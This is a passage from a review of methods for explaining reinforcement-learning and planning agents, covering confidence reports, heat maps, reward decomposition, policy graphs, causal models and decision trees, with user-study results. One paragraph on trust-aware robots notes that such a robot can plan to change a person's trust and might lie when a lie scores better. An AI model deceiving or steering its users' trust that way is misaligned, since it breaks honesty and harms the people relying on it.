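Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people and found shortcomings in confidence scores and benefits in counterfactual explanations. In *Evaluating human like explanations for robot actions* (2022), people without technical training preferred a robot that stated its probability of success to one that cited its Q-values. This shows that people find a probability easier to accept than a raw expected reward, but not that they draw the right conclusion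 from it.

A stated probability can also match the robot's calculation and still be wrong. Suppose the sensor in the first example is broken and never raises an alarm. Its silence carries no information, so the chance of danger remains 20 percent, high enough to justify gear. A robot that still assumes an 80 percent detection rate would report 95 percent confidence that the building is safe. In the experiments, the microphone's readings often revealed that the camera was faulty. Wang and colleagues propose adding the possibility of a broken sensor to the model, so that the robot would lower its estimate of the camera's reliability after each mistake.

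Even an accurate confidence figure leaves out most of the robot's belief state. Suppose the robot gives 60 percent to an empty building, 35 percent to gunmen and 5 percent to chemicals. In the next building, the figures for gunmen and chemicals are reversed. The robot would report 60 percent confidence that each building is safe, but the first calls for body armour and the second for a chemical suit. The experiments could not show the effect of this missing information because one set of gear protected against everything. Wang and colleagues suggest letting future participants choose between types of gear, which would test whether they know what the danger is.

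The number also doesn't show whether a second look would help. A robot may be unsure because it has taken only one reading or because two good sensors disagree, and a listener might want to send it back in the first case but not the second. Reporting the confidence along with the readings behind it would give the listener more of this information, but the experiments tested the two separately.

### Rules that expose odd decisions

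An engineer cares less about a single belief state than about whether the robot responds sensibly to all the belief states it encounters. This is hard to check when the planner never produces an explicit policy. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning, a common method for large POMDPs, simulates many possible futures from the current belief state, picks the action that does best on average, and starts again after the next observation.

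Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, recover rules from a log of such decisions. An expert writes a rule with a missing value, such as "recommend no gear when the probability of danger is below $x$". A logic solver then finds the $x$ that makes the rule agree with as many logged decisions as possible. The program flags decisions that break the completed rule if their belief states are far from any the rule covers.

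Suppose the solver sets $x$ at 0.1 for the scouting robot. If the log contains a single recommendation of no gear at 0.11, the program can ignore it as a borderline case. A recommendation of no gear at 0.35 deserves attention. The planner may have run too few simulations, or the recommendation may have been right for a reason the rule omits, such as the teammate already wearing gear. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to investigate.

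The rule is also a useful explanation because it states the threshold, which a confidence level leaves out. But it only summarises what the planner did, not how the planner computed it. It also depends on the expert asking about the right variables. The researchers tested the method on a standard puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors and on a mobile robot that regulates its speed, but not with users.

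### When the hidden state is the user

A robot that adapts its explanations to its listener also has to estimate how much the listener trusts it, which it cannot observe. Asking people in advance may not help much. Gurney and colleagues found that a common questionnaire about people's disposition to trust did not predict how often they followed the robot in two of the reconnaissance experiments. In the third, people with higher scores followed it less. People's first decision was a better guide. In the third experiment, those who followed the robot at the first building followed it about 12 percentage points more often at the remaining buildings than those who did not.

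A POMDP can treat such behaviour as an observation and the user's characteristics as the hidden state. Suppose half of a robot's users are engineers and half are newcomers, and that 60 percent of newcomers and 10 percent of engineers ask what a false alarm is. If a user asks, the probability that they are a newcomer rises from 0.5 to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, by the same calculation used for the buildings. The robot can then choose the explanation with the highest expected reward given that probability, or ask the user a question to find out more.

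Earlier models of this kind estimated trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) combines the observable state of the world with the human partner's trust, which is hidden from the robot. The robot can act to complete the task, to find out how much the person trusts it, or to change that trust to increase later rewards. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) applies the idea to a simulated reconnaissance mission, in which the robot plans its recommendations over all the remaining sites. As with model reconciliation, the designer needs a separate rule to stop such a robot from lying when a lie would work better.

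*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP to choose how to explain a plan. In its system, COMPASS, the hidden state is the user's attention and understanding, and the observations come from the user's feedback. The policy selects the explanation's tone, level of detail and structure, and a large language model writes the text. For example, a robotics expert, an accountant and a visitor would each receive a different explanation of the same schedule on a building site with three robots and one human worker.

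The POMDP controls only the form of these explanations. A separate planner makes the schedule, and the language model may describe that schedule incorrectly even in a suitable tone. Feedback is optional, so the system may have to estimate a user's understanding from very little information. Vázquez and colleagues tested the explanations on 32 people and treat the results as a starting point for a longer study.

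Choosing the reward is also difficult. COMPASS aims for explanations that users accept and that work well for them, but it is much easier to observe whether users accept an explanation than whether they understand it. If the reconnaissance robot had learned from its users' ratings, it would have kept stating its confidence, even to the technician who had to find the broken camera.

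## A game-playing network explained by heat maps and by reward bars

The scouting robot could report on gunmen and chemicals because its designers had named each in its model. A network that learns a video game from the screen contains no such names. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that learned Atari games such as Pong and Breakout this way.

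For every frame, their network's first output, the actor, gives each action a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Its second output, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. During 40 million frames of play, training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. This process does not record why an action is good. Heat maps therefore show which parts of the input the output depends on, while reward bars split the output into different kinds of reward.

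### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

To find the influential parts of the screen for their heat maps, also called saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues remove information. They take the current frame $I$ and a blurred copy $A$, and blend the copy in around one point $(i,j)$:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M.$$

The mask $M$ is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A grey square would also hide the patch, but it would add edges that the network might react to.

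The program then runs the network on both versions of the frame. If $u$ stands for the list of action scores, the patch gets the value

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1.5, so the ball's value is half the sum of the squared changes, ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring a corner lowers only the last score, to 0.4, which gives 0.005, so the ball is bright on the map and the corner is dark. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, colours the result blue, and makes a second map in red for the critic.

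Because the formula squares the differences, the map shows the size of a change but not its direction. A user learns that the ball mattered but not which action it favoured. The map can also highlight a patch that doesn't affect the choice. If blurring a patch raised all three scores by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, but the patch would get a value of 1.5.

The maps changed the researchers' minds about how their agent won at Pong. The agent often finished with a shot its opponent couldn't return, and the researchers had assumed that it first lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen. But little besides the agent's own paddle was bright on the map as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent always behaves the same way.

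Better evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the answer beforehand. They trained networks to copy an expert player, adding pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely move for some networks and random pixels for others. Both kinds reached human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the heat maps clearly distinguished them.

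Thirty-one students then watched one network of each kind play Breakout, first without heat maps and then with them. The share who picked the network without useful hints as the more robust player rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent. With the heat maps, two thirds of the students said the other network mainly used the hint pixels, so most had evidently read the map correctly. Seeing the videos a second time may also have helped a little.

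### Testing the stories people draw from heat maps

People can easily infer what an agent is trying to do from a bright area on a heat map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on heat maps of game-playing agents. In all 46, the researchers took a bright area to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

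Blurring pixels can't settle such claims, because it produces pictures that never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead tested three claims using versions of Atari games whose internal state they could edit. They reasoned that if an agent has learned to recognise something, the bright area of the heat map should follow it when it moves.

The first concerns a well-known strategy in Breakout, in which the player knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. The tunnel was bright on the heat map, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. But the tunnel became dimmer when the researchers shifted the whole wall left and brighter when they shifted it right. Mirroring the screen also changed the pattern, so the brightness depended partly on where the tunnel was.

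In heat maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The agent may use the score to track its progress through a game that always runs the same way. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died early, yet the score stayed about as bright as before. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not what the agent used it for or how much a wrong score would harm its play.

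The third claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames mostly did not confirm this. One of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), which disappeared when the researchers themselves moved the enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Greydanus and colleagues could accept most of this. They write that satisfying explanations will take many techniques, and their hint-pixel experiment shows only that a map can locate an influential area. They also give a good example of using a map to find a hypothesis. The map of a weak Ms. Pacman player showed no response to the ghosts, so they checked the game's rewards and found that being caught carried no penalty. Their explanation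 of the Pong player goes beyond what the map shows and would need a test, such as an opponent that moves less predictably.

The critique is also limited, because it covers only one trained agent per game and its Breakout test refutes only a general claim about tunnels. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel where it usually digs one. But a user told that it "aims at tunnels" would wrongly expect it to do so elsewhere too.

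### Splitting the reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the network's output. Many games give rewards for several things, and ordinary training adds them into a single number. Their method keeps the reward types $c$ apart, so that the expected total is a sum of readable parts:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

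The agent still takes the action with the highest total, but it can also display a bar for each part.

The parts must all assume the same future behaviour. When the agent reaches a new state $s'$, the program first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total there. It then moves every $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+).$$

An earlier method estimated the value of each reward type as if the agent would next do whatever was best for that type alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its bars showed that taking the treasure would have ended the game, while staying appeared to lead to both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, although the agent never set off for either. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their own rule leads to the correct value for each reward type when the values are stored in a table.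 They have no such proof for networks, but in the grid world a simple network came very close to the correct values.

Suppose a spaceship in a game can turn left or right, and its network predicts these rewards:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore collected | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Enemies destroyed | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Time bonus | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Damage | −8 | −3 | −5 |
| Fuel | −4 | −2 | −2 |
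| Total | 5 | 2 | +3 |

The ship turns left. Users can answer the contrastive question "why left rather than right?" by comparing the bars for the two actions side by side, but five pairs of bars are a lot to read. The program therefore looks for a minimal sufficient explanation, here the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The disadvantages of turning left add up to 7. The ore alone (6) is not enough, but ore and destroyed enemies add up to 9, so the explanation can omit the time bonus.

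The program also picks the disadvantages that make both reasons necessary. Without the smaller advantage, only the 6 points for ore would remain. Damage alone (5) does not outweigh them, but damage and fuel together (7) do. The full explanation is that the ship turned left because the expected gains in ore and destroyed enemies outweighed the expected increases in damage and fuel use. Khan's rule for the course adviser is stricter because it counts everything it omits at the lowest possible value, and it usually requires more reasons.

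Reward bars are more faithful than an explanation inferred from a heat map, because the agent adds up the numbers they show to choose its action. But they don't show why the network predicts more ore on the left, and that prediction may be wrong.

Reward bars can also surprise the people who built the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a network to land a simulated spacecraft. Like many designers, they added small rewards to speed up learning, for example for slowing down and getting closer to the landing pad. The bars showed that these extra rewards determined almost every decision, even close to the ground, where the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. Their case studies were meant for experts and involved no users.

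### Heat maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Several of the same researchers then tested both kinds of explanation on people without training in AI. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple strategy game in which a tank has to attack one of the four objects around it, such as enemy forts and friendly towns. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses them for damage to friends or itself. The network had learned the values of six reward types over 30,000 games.

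The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, were divided into four groups. One saw no explanations, one saw heat maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. The heat maps were made by changing whole objects instead of blurring pixels, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 percent. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the tank would attack and then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

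The researchers scored these descriptions for four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw none (p = 0.005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where 100 means grasping all four ideas. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over none. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), but the difference for heat maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

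The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Eight people noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for hurting friends even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars accurately showed a flaw in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and its estimates still allowed for such attacks although it no longer made them. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen heat maps.

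The benefit mostly disappeared when people had to predict the tank's decisions, which is a harder test. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, no group improved over time, and each of the four groups did best at several decisions. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations were hardly needed. At three others, the group with no explanations did best and the group with both kinds did worst. When the tank attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

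Reward bars did seem to help at the three decisions involving an enemy tank. Many people expected the agent to attack the tank to protect a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks as long as it had another enemy to attack. None of its six reward types covered tanks, and people who had seen the bars realised more often that a fort was worth more than a tank.

The explanations that led to better descriptions also took more effort and time. People who saw reward bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only heat maps. The group that saw both spent more extra time than the two explanations would have added separately, assuming they studied no more heat maps than the heat-map-only group did. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a first report on the same experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) counted 17 times when people in this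 group ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

Part of the burden came from the design. This group had 24 bars with five heat maps for each, far more maps than the group with heat maps alone. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of combining two kinds of explanation from that of giving people more of one. The tutorial also compared a heat map to where the AI's eyeballs fall. This comparison makes the map easy to understand, but Atrey and colleagues found that researchers were adopting the same interpretation without testing it.

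### Showing what would have happened

Reward bars express an alternative in points, which may mean little to a user. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the alternative as a video. Their agents each drive a car on a simulated motorway. At a given moment, the program forces the car to take its second-best action and lets it drive on as usual for seven steps. It then returns to the same moment and shows what the car actually did. The user sees the alternative as a red car that separates from the real one.

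Showing every moment would take too long, so the program selects those where the choice made the most difference. It compares the network's own estimates $V$ of the states that the two cars have reached after $k$ steps:

$$\bigl|\,V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{i+k}) - V(s^{\text{alternative}}_{i+k})\,\bigr|.$$

Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes of each agent and then said which of two behaviours it weighted more heavily. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each with a different agent.

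| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than everything else in both studies, while videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. Amitai and colleagues say that videos alone and bars alone each did better than guessing. But their sample question has only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time, and only the combination clearly does better than that.

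It is also unclear why the combination worked. According to the paper, people who were shown only bars saw them just for the action the car had chosen, while the combination also included bars for the alternative. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had recommended, rather than from the video.

When participants in the second study ranked the three types of explanation, 57 percent put the videos first and 53 percent put the combination last, although the combination had helped them most. One found it "too confusing". Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, and in the first study the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) came from people who saw no explanation and gave the fewest correct answers. If the researchers had asked only for preferences, they would have recommended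 the videos alone, which did no better than the bars and much worse than the combination.

Like the alternative plans that Krarup and colleagues show to users, the videos have the weakness of showing a consequence without its cause. They also work only if changing one action changes what happens afterwards. When Amitai and colleagues selected scenes by how far the network rated its best action above the others, the car usually returned to its original course at once, so the two videos were almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a series of actions instead of one.

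### When the reward has no parts

Anyone who can run a network on altered images can make a heat map of it. For reward bars, a designer has to divide the reward, before training begins, into types that mean something to people. This was easy for the strategy game and the spacecraft, but in Breakout every point comes from hitting bricks, so there is nothing to divide. Reward bars also can't be made for a network already trained on total rewards, because it has no separate values to display.

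*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a program that divides the reward into parts by itself. It looks for parts that an agent can pursue one at a time without collecting the others. No one has to specify the types in advance, but a person still has to work out what each part stands for before its bar can explain anything. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends separate values to actor-critic agents, mainly to help designers find out why training fails.

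More recent methods split the expected reward by when it will arrive, which works for any agent's reward. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) presents a network that estimates when each future reward will arrive and how large it will be. Existing Atari agents can learn to do this with little loss in performance. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, likewise explain an action by the outcomes expected at each later step, because a single total hides their order. A user could then see that the agent turned the spaceship left because it expected to reach ore in ten steps, if the designer had also given ore a name.

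In the Ms. Pacman study of 2025, heat maps did not help people identify an agent's goal, and showing expected rewards broken down by time helped only a little. These results are evidence against giving heat maps to users without further help. They are weaker evidence about reward bars, because the participants learned when the agent expected rewards and how large they were, but not what the rewards were for.

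Saulières describes how Rietz and colleagues (2023) combine reward bars with agents that first choose a subtask and then the actions to carry it out. Dividing the reward explains individual actions, while the list of subtasks gives users an outline of the whole policy.

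## An opaque agent described from its behaviour alone

Heat maps and reward bars require access to the agent's network, but outsiders can often only watch what the agent does. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, showed how a robot can answer questions from a graph of its recorded behaviour, whether its controller is a hand-written program or a neural network. For example, a factory robot might answer that it moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. This answer describes when the robot moves north but not its goal in doing so.

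*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds intentions to a policy graph. An observer estimates these intentions from what the agent does, whereas a BDI program stores its intentions explicitly.

### From recordings to intentions

The agents play a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and deliver it. The researchers recorded 1,500 games and replaced each game state with a short list of readable predicates, such as "the cook is holding a dish" or "the pot is finished". For every situation $s$, a program counts how often the cook took action $a$ and ended up in situation $s'$. The result is a policy graph, with situations as nodes and the estimated probabilities $P(s', a \mid s)$ on the arrows between them. Building it does not require the agent's rewards or code.

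The user then proposes desires. A desire $d$ consists of a set of situations $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would fulfil the desire in those situations. For example, a cook who is holding soup and facing the serving counter fulfils the desire to deliver soup by using the counter. The graph shows how often the cook is in such a situation and how often it then takes the action. If the cook never takes the action, the user can drop the desire.

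The cook spends most of its time in other situations, so the program also calculates how likely each of these is to lead to fulfilment. The strength of an intention is

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last}(p)),$$

where $p$ runs over all paths from $s$ to a situation in $S_d$ that do not fulfil the desire on the way. $P(p)$ is the product of the probabilities along the path. The program works backwards from $S_d$ and stops when the contributions become negligible.

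Suppose a cook with an empty dish stands next to a finished pot. It has a 0.9 probability of reaching the counter with soup, and from there a 0.8 probability of delivering it. If the cook never gets another chance after a failed attempt, its intention to deliver soup is 0.8 at the counter and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the pot.

The user also sets a commitment threshold, below which the program does not attribute an intention. At a threshold of 0.7, the program attributes to the cook an intention to deliver soup both at the pot and at the counter. At 0.75, it attributes that intention only at the counter and cannot explain what the cook does at the pot. If both situations are equally common, the program explains twice as much behaviour at the lower threshold, but the cook fulfils the attributed intentions 76 percent of the time instead of 80.

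### What, how and why

In one recorded situation, a cook is holding a dish next to a finished pot. If a user asks what the cook intends to do, the program lists every desire whose strength passes the threshold. In this case it lists delivering soup, with a strength of 0.82.

If the user asks how the cook plans to do that, the program finds a route through the graph by repeatedly moving to the next situation with the strongest intention. It answers that the cook will take the soup, go right, go down and hand the soup over. This is only the most promising route, and the cook may do something else, so a second version of the answer samples many possible continuations and separates those that succeed from those in which the intention falls below the threshold.

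To answer why the cook takes an action, the program calculates how much the action is expected to strengthen an intention:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, I_d(s') - I_d(s).$$

For taking the soup, it reports a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. This makes an indispensable step look almost pointless. The cook nearly always takes the soup in this situation, so the intention's strength beforehand already accounts for that step. Outside $S_d$, the increases for all the agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, average zero. An action the agent always takes therefore has an increase of zero, however necessary it is.

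If an action is expected to weaken every intention, the program can still explain it as a gamble, such as buying a lottery ticket, and report the chance and size of a gain. If this explanation also fails, the program classifies the action as unintentional.

### How well the graphs describe the cooks

At a threshold of 0.5, the best result came from a cook in a kitchen where its partner had to pass it onions and dishes over a counter. The program attributed an intention to this cook 77 percent of the time and estimated that it would fulfil 91 percent of these intentions. In a simpler kitchen, the program attributed an intention to the cooks that specialised in delivering soup only about 15 percent of the time.

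The graphs also showed that one cook did nothing useful. Its team scored about 102 points, but the cook never reached a situation in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires, and its partner did all the work. An auditor who saw only the team's score could easily have missed this.

The 91 percent is an estimate computed from the graph, not a count of soups delivered in new games. It is correct only if the predicates capture everything that affects what happens next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues check this by building a substitute cook that chooses actions at the frequencies recorded in the graph. The substitutes for one cook scored 1 to 5 percent below the original in the three kitchens reported. Another cook scored about 108 points in the kitchen with the shared counter, but its substitutes based on the two simplest lists of predicates scored nothing. Adding the direction of the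 partner to the predicates restored the score.

Yet the intention measures for that second cook were nearly the same for the lists that failed and those that worked. A graph can therefore seem to explain an agent well while leaving out something the agent needs to do its job. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not test whether the answers help users.

### Why not something else?

Policy graphs are less useful for explaining foils, the actions an agent could have taken but didn't. If the cook never put the dish down in a certain situation, the graph contains no information about what would have happened if it had. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a causal model learned during the agent's training. The agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and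 train units to destroy their opponent.

The researchers first draw a graph by hand that shows which quantities affect which others and through which action. For example, workers can build supply depots, depots allow more units, and units destroy the enemy's units and buildings. A program then uses regression on the agent's experience to estimate the size of each effect. To explain an action, the program follows the graph from the action to the rewards and reports only the first and last links.

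For a "why not" question, the program also works out the conditions that would have made the other action right, then reports how they differ from the actual ones. Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the program calculates that it would need three before barracks were the right choice. The program answers that the agent built the depot to get more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

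Madumal and colleagues showed 120 people clips of the agent with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with actions broken into smaller steps | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables, using one of Khan's templates | 8.97 |
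| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The simpler causal explanation was significantly better than the last two conditions, but it did not significantly raise trust or people's ratings of how well they understood the agent. In the Ms. Pacman study, by contrast, people felt they understood more than they did.

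The explanations may have taught participants how to play StarCraft rather than how this agent decides, because the causal model describes how actions affect the game. Either kind of knowledge would help them predict an agent that plays sensibly. Participants' previous experience of StarCraft did not correlate with their scores, which counts somewhat against this interpretation. A test with an agent that plays badly in a consistent way would help to show which they had learned.

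### Small trees and short rules

A policy graph can have too many nodes to read, so other methods condense a policy into a decision tree or a list of rules. Saulières counts 17 works that approximate a trained policy by a decision tree, nine that use a graph and two that use rules.

The most drastic reductions come from Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*. Their program needs a complete MDP and not just recordings. It computes an optimal policy, discards states in which the choice makes no difference, and builds a tree for the rest. It then removes branches as long as the tree $T$ remains almost as good as the optimum when starting from the initial state $s_0$:

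$$|V^{T}(s_0) - V(s_0)| \le \varepsilon.$$

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10 percent chance of sliding it south instead. An earlier version of the program needed a tree with 33 nodes. Discarding irrelevant states reduced this to 21 with no loss, and allowing the chance of success to fall by up to 0.001 reduced it to five. The other examples in the table come from computer networks and protocols.

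| Task | Nodes before | Nodes after | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a hillside | 33 | 5 | Go up to the edge, then right, then down |
| Two stations sharing a data line | 125 | 5 | Let station 1 finish or handle its collision, otherwise turn to station 2 |
| Five processes competing for a resource | 171,373 | 1 | One rule for the first process, with all other choices left to chance |
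| Ten processes passing tokens | 1,317 | None | Any order works |

With an allowed loss of 0.01, the trees for 30 of the 38 test problems had at most 15 nodes, and 18 of those trees had only one. The last two rows of the table are good explanations because someone who asks why the scheduler activated process 3 learns that the choice didn't matter, which is hard to see in a tree with 171,373 nodes.

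The guarantee covers how well the tree performs, not whether it agrees with the original policy. The small tree for the hillside sends the robot up in places where moving right would be safer, so it would misdescribe a robot that follows the optimal policy. Engineers can avoid this problem by installing the tree in the robot, so that the tree controls the robot's actions.

Rules describing an agent's behaviour can be learned from recordings alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that looks for the shortest set of if-then rules consistent with recorded examples. Each example contains a situation, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. In a warehouse where two robots fetch shelves, one rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most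 one cell to the north. Another is that it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east.

These rules are easy to read but describe the robots poorly. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules implied the action a robot took, and the rate rose from about 8 percent early in training to almost 30 percent at the end. The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for movements, probably because a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. The measure is also lenient, because the rules can imply several actions at once and any of them counts as a match.

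The rules require less knowledge of the task than the trees do, but they come with no guarantee about performance. Both depend on their vocabulary of predicates, which people chose for the warehouse and for Overcooked. Programs can also find predicates, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that a split between "high sugar" and "low sugar" at an arbitrary threshold may mean nothing to the user.

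### Reasons or a summary?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues admit that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous and may not be strictly correct, but they defend it as practical because people do it anyway and a graph at least lets them check their guesses against many recorded actions. Dennett goes further, arguing that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour, and that no separate fact inside the system has to confirm this. On this view, a cook wants to deliver soup if it does so in almost every situation where it can, and the graph gives its reason.

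Malle's stricter definition requires a reason to be something the agent had in mind when it decided, which predicting the outcome does not establish. Even a cook that chose its actions at random passed the threshold in a few situations (less than 0.1 percent of the time), because almost anything it did there would eventually fulfil a desire.

One remedy is to measure how much the agent's choices mattered. Kinská and colleagues identify irrelevant states using agency, the difference between the highest and lowest probability of reaching the goal under any policy. Where agency is close to zero, reaching the goal reveals little about what the agent intended. But calculating agency requires a model of actions the agent may never have taken. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also starts from an MDP to define evidence of intentional behaviour, and treats goals as conditions the agent may eventually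 reach.

An observer can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly without knowing the reason for it. The Breakout networks that depended on hint pixels looked the same to observers as those that did not. A policy graph with predicates for the ball and the bricks would probably have attributed the same intentions to both.

It is also hard to prove an attributed intention wrong. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) describes a car that seems to intend to change to the lane on its right. According to the graph, its best action is to accelerate and turn right, but it brakes. The paper's explanation is that braking probably serves other desires that nobody had yet included. That may well be true, but if researchers can always add another desire, they can explain any behaviour in hindsight.

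*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious about a similar inference. One agent in its simulated rescue mission can clear rubble. According to a decision tree learned from the agent's behaviour, it checks only for unexplored rooms. The paper infers that the agent is currently interested in exploring, but calls this a possible intent because the tree does not model causes.

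The evidence better supports reading these descriptions as summaries of what an agent tends to bring about than as its reasons for acting. Such a summary is often what a user needs to work alongside the agent. Showing that an outcome is the agent's reason for acting requires further evidence, either from inside the network or from changing the agent's circumstances. For example, if a cook agent wants to deliver soup, it should look for another route when someone blocks its usual one.

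### Outside the recorded situations

Such a test may lead to situations that are missing from the graph. This happened by accident in one Overcooked game. A cook was waiting for a dish while its partner kept putting onions on the counter between them. When the cook had soup and was next to the serving counter, it was facing an onion, a combination absent from the recordings. It alternated between trying to pick up the onion and turning, and never delivered the soup.

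The graph had no node for this situation, so the program could not attribute an intention to the cook. It could have used the most similar recorded situation, the one that differed in the fewest predicates, but this would probably have suggested that the cook was about to deliver. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the cook had learned to keep the counter clear of onions and became confused. They did not test this explanation, which is plausible but is the same kind of guess as the stories researchers tell about heat maps.

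A missing node shows the user that the description no longer applies, but trees and rules can hide this because they may give an answer for situations that nobody recorded. Veronese and colleagues tested their rules on robots in larger warehouses and in ones with fewer requested shelves. The rules generally matched the robots' actions less well, especially in the larger warehouses, but still matched fairly well for loading a shelf. Some rules are therefore safer to carry over than others, but users need new recordings to find out which.

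## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans are read from its activations

An Overcooked cook that nearly always delivers its soup may be following a plan or just reacting well to each situation, and recordings of its behaviour can't show which. Researchers have looked for plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game that is hard to play well without planning. The player moves around a grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

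*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban very well. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the rules, so any planning it does is learned through ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that later researchers studied has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, it runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, which update each square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares.

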